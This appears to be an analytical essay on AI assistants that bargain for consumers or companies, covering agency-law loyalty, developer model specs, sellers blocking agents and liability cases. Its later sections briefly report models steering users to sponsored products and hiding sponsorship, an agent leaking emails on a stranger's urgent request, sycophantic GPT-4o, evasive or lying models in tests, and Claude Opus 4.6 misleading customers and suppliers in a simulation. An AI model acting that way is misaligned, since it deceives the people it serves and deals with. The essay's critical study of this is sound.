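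In March 2021, Illinois capped the annual cost of consumer loans, including fees, at 36%. In *Credit for me but not for thee*, Bolen, Elliehausen and Miller (2023) compared unsecured instalment loans there with those in neighbouring Missouri, which had no cap. The number of loans to subprime borrowers, who have poor credit records, fell by 38%. The average size of the remaining loans rose by 35%, so the total amount lent to these borrowers fell by about 16%.

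This is probably because a small loan costs almost as much to process as a large one. If a lender spends $60 on each loan, six months' interest at 36% a year covers that on a $1,000 loan ($180) but not on a $300 loan ($54). Banks that lost fee income under the CARD Act could still have raised their interest rates. The Illinois cap covered every charge, so a lender that could not cover its costs had little choice but to refuse the loan or offer a bigger one.

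Bolen and colleagues surveyed only borrowers who had lost access to loans. Many said their finances had got worse, but their answers don't show how much other borrowers saved. A 2025 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looked at three states with 36% caps, including Illinois. *Loan Rate Cap Leaves Vulnerable Illinois Residents With Few Options* (2026), an article against the cap by the advocacy group Independent Women, reports that the study found that credit shrank and missed payments did not improve. This counts against supporters' expectation that caps would keep people out of financial trouble. But if many households had relied on the lost loans to get by, missed payments should have risen.

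### How companies might respond to protective assistants

Protection seems most likely to help people when they value it at more than it costs, they overlooked it when choosing a seller, and the company has profits to give up. It is more likely to fail if the company can tell in advance whom it will have to protect, because it can then pay those people less or turn them away. None of these studies involved AI assistants, so applying their results to the ladder of leanings requires inference. A law also binds every competitor, while a protective default may bind only one company's assistant. That company could not simply raise its price unless customers noticed and wanted the protection.

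Requiring honesty should cause the least pass-through. Craswell accepts that prices need not rise if the law punishes only breaches that some sellers can avoid at no cost, although he thinks such breaches are hard to define. Lying about a deadline is about as close to such a breach as one can get, because an insurer that never does it loses nothing when its assistant refuses to lie. The same probably holds for exploiting a policyholder's known mistake, such as leaving a zero off a claim, since an insurer that meant to pay valid claims in full never counted on the savings.

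Telling people about their rights costs some companies much more than others. Suppose one policyholder in fifty has a flooded kitchen each year, and half of them already know enough to get £8,500 while the rest settle for £5,500. The average cost per policy is £140. If the assistant informs everyone, the cost rises to £170, and in a competitive market the premium also rises by £30. People who would have missed out pay the extra £30 but can expect £60 more in claims. People who already knew their rights pay the extra £30 and gain nothing, because other policyholders' ignorance no longer keeps premiums down. An insurer that had always explained its cover was already paying £170 per policy, so its costs stay the same and its competitors lose their price advantage.

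Craswell's point about warranties also applies to protective terms. A right to reopen the settlement if damp appears helps policyholders who value it above its cost, but the others would be better off choosing whether to have it. Seidmann (2016) models a monopolist whose customers rarely read the small print, and finds that banning only the worst terms may lead it to stop offering its better ones, which can hurt naive buyers too. Requiring efficient terms raises welfare in the same model. According to *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection*, protection works where most buyers believe what sellers tell them, but is counterproductive where most are already wary.

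Giving the weaker party a larger share of the surplus gives companies a more direct reason to recover the money through higher prices. If the insurer's assistant paid every claimant £1,500 more, the premium would again rise by £30, and the average policyholder would get back only what they had paid in. A retailer could respond even faster, by adding $10 to the opening price if it knows its assistant will always concede $10. If the customer's agent pushes for the better deal instead, the company may refuse to deal with that agent, as some platforms already do.

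Refusing one-sided deals works like a private version of the Illinois cap. If a borrower's assistant rejects every loan above 36%, some lenders may make a better offer, but a borrower who needs $300 may get no loan. The insurer in the flooded kitchen case can't back out of the claim, but it can still charge more next year or decline to renew the policy.

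## What does an assistant owe the person it represents?

An assistant that bargains for a tenant or a policyholder should take that person's side because its job is to represent them, as a lawyer's is to represent a client. This duty doesn't depend on the person being exploited or vulnerable, so it applies equally to a rich landlord's assistant facing a poor tenant. It helps weaker parties mainly because they have usually had nobody to act for them. The harder problems are practical, since the company that runs the assistant may have reasons to favour someone else, and the seller may refuse to deal with the assistant at all.

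### The four duties of an agent

Under American agency law, one person becomes another's agent when both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, focuses on four duties the agent then owes. The table applies these duties to the flooded kitchen, assuming the policyholder has an assistant.

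| Duty | What it requires of a human agent | What the policyholder's assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act only for the principal and take no secret profit | Settle without any reward from the insurer |
| Disclosure | Tell the principal what they would want to know | Pass on every offer and mention the hotel cover |
| Care | Show the competence and diligence normal in the role | Check the policy before naming a figure |
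| Obedience | Stay within the authority given and follow lawful instructions | Accept nothing below the minimum the policyholder has set |

The duty of loyalty covers gains the principal never expected. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000. The agent is not allowed to bill the full $10,000 and keep the difference, even though the principal was willing to pay that much. An agent who breaks the duty of obedience may also have to pay the principal back. If the principal set a $100 limit for a courier and the agent spent $150, the agent may owe the extra $50.

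If the policyholder wants to take £4,000 today for the £9,000 claim, the duties of disclosure and obedience suggest that the assistant should explain what the claim is worth and how the ombudsman works, and then accept the offer if the policyholder still wants it.

Loyalty does not permit fraud. A human agent who deceives a third party remains personally liable, even when the lie benefits the principal. A tenant's assistant may therefore press hard for a lower rent but may not invent a competing offer.

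### Paying $25 too much

The shopping agent that picks a $450 offer over a $425 one because its provider has a deal with the seller would pass most checks. It follows the user's instructions by buying the right item within the $500 limit, and it can do this without saying anything false. It breaches only its duties of loyalty and disclosure. Riedl and Desai point out that developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that these aims, as developers usually understand them, don't include loyalty to the user over the company that deploys the agent.

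If the provider's agents make a million such purchases, users lose $25 million between them, but nobody loses enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

A deployer can easily make a model disloyal to its users. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 models by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which most models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Models also hid the sponsorship from users and, when instructed to in their system prompts, promoted payday loans. They did this by leaving out better options or describing them less favourably, without lying outright. The tests did not measure how many deployers make their models behave this way.

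*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives Amazon as an example of a company with the incentive. Its Alexa for Shopping agent, launched in May 2026, uses a customer's shopping history to recommend and buy products. Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products, or its advertisers', against the alternatives. Amazon therefore has a conflict of interest, but this does not prove that the agent gives worse recommendations.

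An AI agent can also fail its user even if no one has paid to influence it. It processes the counterparty's messages together with its user's instructions and cannot always tell whom it should obey. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that disclosed 124 emails, some containing bank account numbers and medical records, after someone other than its owner called the request urgent. In a negotiation, the most damaging leak would be the user's reservation value. An insurer that learned the policyholder would take £4,000 would have little reason to offer much more.

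Other failures are careless. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. It is hard to say when such a mistake breaches the duty of care. Courts judge a surgeon or a broker by what competent members of the profession do, but AI agents have no profession, and a benchmark score does not show how a careful agent would have behaved. A standard for bargaining might start with the automatic profit check that would have stopped many of the loss-making supply contracts in the experiments. A company that left out a safeguard this easy to add would struggle to argue that it took reasonable care.

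Asking the agent to explain its choice is not a reliable remedy. Studies cited by Cheong and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. The shopping agent might say it chose the $450 offer for faster delivery, even though delivery speed did not affect the choice. A record of every offer the agent found would be better evidence.

### Putting the duty on companies

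Because nobody can sue software, only people or companies can usefully owe a duty of loyalty. Genasci Smith and colleagues, whose proposal Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published in August 2026, would impose it on both the developer and the deployer. These companies would have at least four obligations:

1. Disclose any commercial relationship, such as a referral fee, that could influence the agent's choices.
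2. Do not let the agent steer users toward the company's own products or its partners' in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
4. Obtain the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The first obligation would require the provider to disclose its deal with the seller who charged $450. The second would probably forbid choosing that seller, although a provider might argue that an extra $25, about 6% of the lower price, does not "materially" harm anyone. The third matters especially in bargaining, because an agent learns how much its user can afford and how urgently they need a deal. It would bar a provider from selling that information to landlords or using it to set its own prices. A lawyer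 who misuses a client's information commits a breach even if the client suffers no loss, and Genasci Smith and colleagues want the same principle applied here.

The duty would cover only the task the user delegated. A company whose agent books a hotel would owe loyalty in choosing the hotel, but would not be responsible for the user's finances in general. American pension law already works this way, making a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. The proposal would begin with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties, so an agent choosing a washing machine might not be covered until years later.

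Genasci Smith and colleagues think companies will owe this duty only if Congress or regulators create it. Agency law is the model for it, but that law applies only when the principal controls the agent, and users have little control over the companies behind their assistants. The draft AI AGENT Act would create part of the duty by prohibiting agents from benefiting their providers at users' expense.

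Consumer Reports, an American non-profit best known for testing products, thinks a provider could take on the role voluntarily. Its *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* starts from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every state has adopted. Under this law, software can make a binding contract that no human has reviewed, so a user is normally bound by a bad bargain their agent makes. A narrow exception covers errors that the seller could have prevented. For example, if a shop had agreed with the user to check purchases against a spending limit and failed to do so, the user might be able to reverse an order above the limit.

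The provider's legal position depends partly on how the agent operates. An agent that logs in with its user's password looks like the user, and it may be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Consumer Reports describes an alternative in which an organisation runs the agent under the organisation's own identity, with limited permissions from the user. The organisation would then be the user's legal agent and might owe a duty of care. It could also promise loyalty in its terms of service without waiting for Congress to act, but a provider that depends on commissions has little reason to do so.

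According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* page, Consumer Reports and Stanford researchers are developing prototypes of such agents. Supporters of the idea disagree about what loyalty means. At a discussion reported in Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*, some participants asked whether an agent need only avoid harming its user or must also advance the user's interests. The distinction matters for the $450 purchase, where a provider could say it did no harm, since the user paid $50 less than their limit, but could hardly say it advanced the user's interests. For financial products, Consumer Reports has chosen the stricter standard, which makes the consumer's financial interests the primary objective.

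### Whether a company can be loyal to its users

Cheong and colleagues doubt that agency law fits AI agents at all. The law assumes one principal who controls one agent, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the user, the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it and the one that built the product. The user cannot see or change most of what those companies have done. When something goes wrong, it may be impossible to prove which company caused it.

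This is a good argument against treating the software as a legal agent, but a weaker one against imposing duties on the companies. Cheong and colleagues themselves point to laws that divide responsibility among several firms, such as the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. They also suggest that the law could require a company that holds the evidence to prove it was not at fault. Responsibility is fairly easy to divide in the shopping example, because the company that signed the deal with the seller knows about it and can stop it from influencing the agent. It would be harder if training had given a model a preference for certain brands that nobody intended.

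Another objection comes from an older debate about social media. In the mid-2010s, the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those a financial adviser owes to clients. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen replied that these companies' directors already owe duties to shareholders. A social network that sells advertising earns more when people spend longer on it and reveal more about themselves, so they thought it could not be loyal to both its users and its shareholders.

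Balkin answered that a duty to shareholders does not entitle a company to break the law, so a statutory duty to users would take priority. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that companies in healthcare and finance already manage duties to patients and clients alongside those to shareholders. The comparison with social media also has limits. Cheong and colleagues note that a social network serves many people with conflicting interests and seldom receives a specific task from any of them, whereas a shopping agent is given one. It is much easier to say what loyalty requires when someone has asked for a particular washing machine at the lowest price.

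The legal conflict may therefore be manageable, but the commercial one remains. A provider that gives up commissions has to earn money another way, probably by charging users. Some people might reasonably prefer a free agent that sometimes costs them $25 to a loyal one that charges $20 a month. Someone who buys one such item a year would save money with the free agent, but someone who buys one every month would lose $60 a year by using it.

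The best case for relying on disclosure is that agency law lets a principal consent to a conflict of interest if they know the relevant facts. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that disclosure works only if people have the time and skill to use it, and have somewhere else to go. An agent's user also does not see the offers that the agent rejected. The notice on American credit card statements changed the behaviour of very few customers, which gives their view some support.

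The effect would depend on what the provider discloses. Users would learn almost nothing from a line in the terms of service saying that "partners may influence results". If the agent showed both offers, with the commission beside the more expensive one, the user could choose the $425 offer in seconds. But the seller would then lose most of the advantage of the deal, and the user would lose much of the convenience of delegating the purchase. For routine purchases, a duty not to steer the user seems more practical than a disclosure before each one.

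### What loyalty did for annuity buyers

Annuities, which are insurance contracts that turn savings into retirement income, provide some evidence on whether a duty of loyalty changes anything. American insurers commonly pay brokers a commission for selling them. Variable annuities, whose value depends on investment funds, are hard for buyers to compare. Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang found that their sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

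In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would have made brokers act as fiduciaries when advising on retirement savings. Sales of high-cost variable annuities then fell by 52%, and insurers offered relatively more low-cost ones. Egan and his co-authors estimate that investors were better off overall. The rule had little time to operate before a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018, so much of the change probably came from companies preparing for it.

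Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi instead compared annuity sales near the borders between states whose courts hold all brokers to a fiduciary duty and states whose courts do not. They found that the duty raised the risk-adjusted return on the annuities people bought by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, or about $250 a year on savings of $100,000.

Both results suggest that the duty does more than add paperwork. They are also encouraging for AI agents in one respect, because a provider can change how its agent ranks products for every user at once, without retraining thousands of salespeople. But researchers can measure an annuity's fees and returns. Loyalty is harder to check when an agent chooses a sofa or a hotel, because a more expensive option may suit the user better. Brokers also face lawsuits and regulators, and the studies don't show what a promise of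 loyalty would achieve without either.

### When sellers refuse the agent

A loyal agent is little use if the seller will not deal with it. Companies have shut out consumers' digital helpers before. Block Party, an app that let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet, failed after Twitter ended its free access. American law gives shoppers' agents no general right to access a shop's website.

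The leading dispute concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity whose assistant can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's store. Perplexity did not identify the assistant as an AI agent, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under a federal law against computer hacking and a similar California law, and in March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to stop.

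The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) overturned that order in August. The court held that, on the evidence so far, it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. It added that an injunction would reduce consumer choice. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not find customers the best price, but the court considered this weak evidence of harm to Amazon. On 10 September the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

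The Ninth Circuit's decision does not give agents a right to shop on Amazon, and the court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent on 20 September, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. Since the customer is a party to those terms, a shopper who sends an agent may be the one breaking the contract.

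Amazon has some reasonable concerns. It says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta says the agent cannot see passwords. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which is less obviously a problem for customers. Retailers like Amazon want human visitors because they can show them advertisements and suggest extra purchases, as Goswami explains in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026). By late September, Amazon was planning to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, has however welcomed Muse.

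The court's reasoning may also create a difficulty for the HAI proposal. Perplexity won because its assistant counted as the user's tool, and the Ninth Circuit left open whether the result would change if Perplexity had more control over the assistant. A law that treats the provider as the user's fiduciary would emphasize the provider's responsibility for what the assistant does, so sellers might argue that the provider, not the user, is entering their systems. Congress could avoid this by granting access in the same law that imposes the duty.

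Car dealers could shut out agents more quietly, by declining to send them a written price. Zach Shefska argues in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026) that dealers should be allowed to check whether an agent has its customer's authority, but should need a compelling reason to withhold a price they would give a human. Shefska runs CarEdge, which sells AI negotiation tools to car buyers, so he has an interest in the answer. He expects dealers to welcome agents eventually, because an agent with a budget and a chosen car model takes up less of a salesperson's time. That seems more likely for dealers who compete on price than for those who profit from buyers' inexperience.

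Sellers can also weaken an agent's loyalty to its user by approving some agents and blocking others. A provider whose agent needs a large retailer's permission has a reason not to bargain too hard with that retailer or send shoppers elsewhere. If the retailer blocks every independent agent, its customers can use only the retailer's own agent.

Even a loyal agent would pay $450 if the shop selling the item for $425 had blocked the agent. The user would lose the same $25 as with the disloyal agent. The duty of disclosure would at least require the agent to name the shops it could not search, so the user could check them before buying.

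## What does a company's assistant owe the person on the other side?

An assistant's duty of loyalty protects the policyholder it represents, but it works against a policyholder who faces the insurer's assistant without one. The insurer's assistant works for the insurer, and any money it concedes on the flooded kitchen is the insurer's. Insurance law requires insurers to treat policyholders fairly, so the assistant can often do that just by obeying the law. Car dealers, landlords and furniture shops owe the other side much less, so an assistant acting for one of them needs some other justification for not pressing its advantage.

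### Secret favours and open limits

Suppose a car dealer tells its assistant to get the best price for a used car and to accept nothing below $18,000. The buyer would pay $20,000. The assistant gathers from her messages that she is raising two children alone and that her old car no longer starts, so it sells her the car for $18,500 without trying for more. The dealer loses $1,500 and will never find out.

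A human salesperson who did this, even out of kindness, would breach the duty of loyalty, because the money was the dealer's to give away. Buyers have reason to worry too, because an assistant that secretly departs from its instructions for a good cause may also do so for a bad one, and neither side could tell.

Askell and Carlsmith rule out this kind of secrecy for Claude. If Claude decides not to do all or part of a task, it should say so, though it need not give its reasons. It should not do a worse job while implying that it is doing its best. A Claude-based assistant that objected to squeezing the buyer would therefore have to tell the dealer, who could then have someone else handle the sale.

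However, loyalty has never required an agent to do everything that might be profitable. A dealer who hires a salesperson knowing she refuses to lie about a car's history cannot complain of betrayal when she refuses. Askell and Carlsmith compare a deployer to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency whose rules of conduct take precedence over the owner's. The owner knows the rules before the worker starts and can go to another agency.

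This reply works only if the dealer can predict what the limit will mean in practice. "Makes no false statement about a car's history" is definite enough, but if the limit is "is considerate toward buyers", the dealer can't tell whether it will cost nothing or $1,500 a car. Anthropic generally prefers to give Claude good judgment over strict rules, and Askell and Carlsmith accept that this makes the model less predictable. That is a bigger drawback here than elsewhere, because advance notice stops the limit from being a betrayal. A small dealer may also never read the developer's policies, so the assistant could state its limits when the dealer sets it up.

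A company's assistant may lose very little by being considerate. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the ruthless agents in Project Swap, Anthropic's book exchange, did better than the cooperative ones by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Michelle Vaccaro's much larger competition, warm and empathetic agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones. But being pleasant to a car buyer is different from charging her $1,500 less, and neither result suggests that a dealer would get that money back.

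### What lawyers may say to the other side

Lawyers have long faced this problem, and the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form, address it in some detail. Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. It also requires the lawyer to reveal a material fact if silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids disclosure. Otherwise a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer facts that would help the other side.

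According to the official comment, negotiators by convention do not treat estimates of value, or claims about what a party would accept, as statements of material fact. A lawyer with authority to pay £10,000 may therefore say that the client will not go above £5,500, but may not say that the policy covers only £5,500 of damage. Under a 2006 opinion from the Bar Association's ethics committee, a lawyer negotiating for an employer may not, for example, claim that a benefit would cost $100 per employee when the lawyer knows it would cost $20.

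The allowance depends on both sides knowing the convention. Another lawyer will hear "we can't go above £5,500" as an opening move, but a policyholder who has never made a claim may believe it and sign. So the people who lose most from this kind of bluff are the ones a protective default is meant to help.

Askell and Carlsmith set a stricter standard. They want Claude to basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, even with a white lie such as praising an unwanted gift. Claude may still decline to reveal things, so an insurer's assistant built on it could offer £5,500 without mentioning the £10,000, but it could not claim that £5,500 was the limit.

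An assistant that keeps a secret without lying has to be consistent about when it stays quiet. Suppose the policyholder asks, "Is that the most you can pay?" If the assistant says yes when that is true and declines to answer only when it is false, then declining reveals that the insurer can pay more. The assistant therefore has to decline in both cases, even when a truthful yes would have closed the deal. Strict honesty thus has a downside for the insurer even when it has nothing to hide, but it gives policyholders more reason to believe the assistant about everything else, such as which receipts the insurer needs. Askell and Carlsmith similarly argue that a model dealing with so many people is in an unusually repeated game, so one useful lie can damage trust in all its later conversations.

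Rule 4.3 covers a lawyer's dealings with people who have no lawyer. The lawyer may not say or imply that they are disinterested, and must try to correct any misunderstanding about whose side they are on. If the person's interests may conflict with the client's, the only legal advice the lawyer may give is to get a lawyer. After making clear that they represent the other side, the lawyer may still negotiate, prepare documents for the person to sign, and explain their own view of what the documents mean.

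Many company assistants would fail this test at the first message. Allstate has named its planned tool a "personal agentic assistant", and names like that encourage customers to think the software works for them. An assistant following Rule 4.3 would begin a conversation about a disputed claim with something like "I handle claims for the insurer and can't advise you on whether to accept." It would repeat this if the customer later asked, "What would you do in my place?"

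The ban on advice is sensible because people tend to trust an expert who sounds friendly, and this one works for an insurer that gains if they settle for less. The assistant can still tell the policyholder what the policy covers, as a good-faith insurer would want, and leave advice on whether to accept £5,500 to an ombudsman or an adviser.

In a 1986 opinion, the Bar Association's ethics committee said that a lawyer who notices that the other side has accidentally left an agreed term out of the final contract should point out the omission. The lawyer does not need the client's permission, because the client has no right to profit from a clerical error. Courts can also undo such profits. In *Stare v. Tate* (1971), a wife's lawyer made an arithmetic error in a divorce settlement. The husband's side noticed and said nothing, and after the divorce the husband sent her a copy of the figures pointing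 out the $100,000 mistake. A California appeals court corrected the agreement in her favour. An assistant that quietly settles a claim for £900 when the policyholder has plainly dropped a zero may therefore gain nothing for its principal and expose it to a lawsuit.

Beyond that, the lawyer's model permits a great deal of silence. In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962), the defence's doctor examined a young man hurt in a car crash and found a dangerous swelling in his aorta, possibly caused by the crash. His own doctors had missed it. The defence lawyers did not tell him, and he settled for $6,500. The Minnesota Supreme Court let him reopen the settlement, mainly because he was a minor at the time and the settlement had needed a court's approval. But it found that the lawyers had no duty to tell him while the parties were adversaries. Today's Model Rules would permit a lawyer to reveal the condition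 to prevent a reasonably certain death, but still would not require it.

A 1980 draft of the American Bar Association's Model Rules would have required lawyers to be fair to the other participants in a negotiation. It would also have barred them from helping to conclude an agreement they knew contained legally prohibited terms or that a court would find unconscionable. The association left both provisions out of the rules it adopted in 1983. James White, a law professor writing at the time, thought that misleading an opponent about one's settling point was the essence of negotiation, and that only scrupulous lawyers would obey a rule against it.

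White's worry is weaker for AI models, because a developer can train the same limit into every copy. The usual defence of a lawyer's silence, that each side has its own advocate, is also weaker when an assistant deals with a customer who has none. The standard for lawyers is therefore a reasonable minimum for a company's assistant, but its allowance for bluffing suits negotiations between two lawyers better than those between a lawyer and a customer.

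### What developers ask of their models

Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party "but without representing their interests in the negotiation". If the other party is an AI agent, Claude need not follow its instructions. Claude should be courteous as long as the agent is, and may grow suspicious if the agent behaves badly. This standard is close to Rule 4.1, except that it doesn't permit bluffing.

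In customer service, Anthropic counts both the shop and the customer in the chat window as Claude's principals, with the shop the more senior. When the two conflict, Claude should normally follow the shop's instructions, even unexplained ones, if they could plausibly have a legitimate business reason. For example, an airline may tell Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably so that passengers do not mistake its remarks for a forecast of delays.

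The shop cannot switch off certain protections, however. By default, and whatever the shop has instructed, Claude should:

- tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere;
- not deceive them in ways that could cause real harm or that they would object to, or manipulate them against their own interests, for instance by inventing a deadline;
- give basic safety information if someone's life is at risk;
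- admit to being an AI when a user sincerely asks;
- not help with clearly illegal actions against them, including breaches of consumer protection law;
- treat them with basic dignity.

Under the third of these, an assistant that learned of a user's aortic swelling could hardly keep the defence lawyers' silence.

The hardest phrase to interpret comes just before this list, where Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude should not follow an instruction that requires "withholding information from them in ways that damage their interests". Read literally, this would rule out bargaining. A shop that asks £900 for a sofa it would sell for £700 is withholding information worth £200 to the buyer. But the same passage also refers to users' "basic interests", which suggests a narrower reading. On that reading, a shop may keep its lowest price secret, as any private seller may, but it may not tell its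 assistant to hide the buyer's right to return the sofa. The test is whether silence would deprive customers of something they are already entitled to. A policyholder is entitled to the hotel, so Claude would have to refuse an instruction to mention it only when asked.

A person's protection also depends on how they come into contact with the assistant. The shopper in the chat window gets every protection on the list. A self-employed upholsterer whom the shop's assistant emails to negotiate a lower rate is not a user, so the assistant owes her only honesty and consideration, although she may need the money more than the shopper does. The status of a shopper who sends their own AI agent is unclear. Askell and Carlsmith assign roles by position in the conversation, which would make an agent in the chat window a user, but they also give an agent negotiating for another person as an example of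 a non-principal. Shoppers who delegate the chat should keep their protection against invented deadlines.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for the models behind ChatGPT, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the business that builds on the model (the "developer"), then the user's. OpenAI recognises that the user of an online shop's chatbot may have different goals from the shop and may not know that the shop has given the model instructions. The shop cannot override some rules, including a general one against breaking the law. Text from third parties carries no authority, so a counterparty who emails "accept this offer now" cannot command the assistant.

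In one of the document's worked examples, OpenAI lets a company use its assistant to make one attempt at keeping a customer, but not to trap them. The company tells the assistant to propose retention offers and under no circumstances to help people unsubscribe. A user asks to unsubscribe and turns down a discount. The assistant should then admit that it can't unsubscribe them directly and point them to a page that might help, rather than offer a bigger discount.

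Otherwise OpenAI gives businesses wide latitude, on the theory that those that restrict their users too much will lose to competitors. But customers usually cannot see a shop's instructions to its assistant, so they cannot avoid the shops with the worst ones, just as they cannot avoid bad warranties they don't read. A shopper would notice an assistant that refused to discuss refunds, but probably not one that steered them toward store credit. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the document that dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and the model's limits, and mention no change to how the model should bargain.

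Microsoft also has a draft code, a 37-page document meant to guide its models from 2027. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes the draft as concerned with keeping humans in control of superintelligence. Solving that much larger problem would not settle how a shop's assistant should treat someone returning a coat, since a model under perfect human control could still mislead customers if the shop told it to.

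Anthropic seems to regard its guidance as unfinished. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. The discussions cover haggling over goods, customer-service disputes and pay, according to Colliander, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to 凤凰网, a person familiar with the work told the newspaper that the company was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. The company wants its agents to be wary of an opponent without becoming paranoid, and has not decided how often an agent should check with its user.

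The law firms can probably help more with honesty than with fair outcomes, since the American legal profession considered a duty of fairness and dropped it. A more useful idea in the report may be the document that Anthropic has explored having users sign, which confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander likens it to a power of attorney, and a company could sign one too. If the car dealer signed a document saying that the assistant will not invent rival buyers and will correct obvious mistakes, the dealer would have accepted those limits before the first sale, and nobody could call them a betrayal.

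### How models have behaved when honesty was costly

A developer's document describes how it wants a model to behave, but training does not always produce that behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, even though the company's published guidance discouraged this. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A deployer that trained a claims assistant to keep settlements low could create a similar gap between what the developer promised and how the assistant treats policyholders.

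Su and colleagues tested models' honesty under commercial pressure in *AI-LieDar* (2024). Simulated customers questioned the models over several turns in scenarios where telling the truth would get in the way of the task, such as selling a product with a serious drawback. Every model was truthful less than half the time, often because it gave vague or evasive answers. Telling the models to be truthful helped but did not stop the lying. These models are now old, and the scenarios were designed to set the employer's goal against the truth, so the figures don't show how often today's assistants lie in ordinary sales.

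A more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, also misled customers when Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had it run a simulated vending-machine business in February 2026. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It told a customer that it had arranged a small refund, then decided not to pay it. It also misled suppliers to get better prices. By Askell and Carlsmith's standard, it should have done neither. Opus 4.6 seems to have realised that it was in a simulation, which may have made it less scrupulous. Few real shops would write such a reckless instruction, but it would be fairly natural for a shop owner to type "maximise profit".

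General instructions are riskier than specific ones. A shop that tells its assistant to refuse refunds after 30 days has made a decision that its customers and a regulator can inspect. A shop that only sets a profit target leaves the assistant to choose how to meet it, and the easiest way is often to mislead people who can't check what it tells them.

### When the company pays for its assistant's words

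The leading case on liability for a chatbot's false statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could book at once and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

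Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and rejected it. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to think one page of the site more reliable than another. He won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but many of them share the ordinary rule about negligent statements that it applies.

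The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, took the same view in guidance to businesses in 2026. It regards a business as responsible for its AI agent's actions as it would be for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. Since 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court.

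These rules give a company its own reason to want an honest assistant. If a car dealer's assistant says that a car has had one owner when it has had four, the dealer may have to take the car back. An assistant that refuses to make the false claim protects the dealer as well as the buyer.

Liability works less well when customers never find out that the assistant's mistake cost them money. Moffatt knew he had a case because the chatbot promised too much, and he had kept a screenshot. If it had told him instead that the airline offered no bereavement fares, he would have paid full price and probably never sued. If companies pay mainly for mistakes that promise customers too much, they will try hardest to prevent those, for instance by having the assistant say as little as possible about refunds.

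British law partly closes this gap, because it also prohibits leaving out information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision, including whether to use a right under a contract. An assistant that answers "what can I claim?" with only half of what the customer can claim could break that rule even if everything it says is true. But someone has to notice the omission first, and the customer is poorly placed to do so.

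### A lease clause with no legal force

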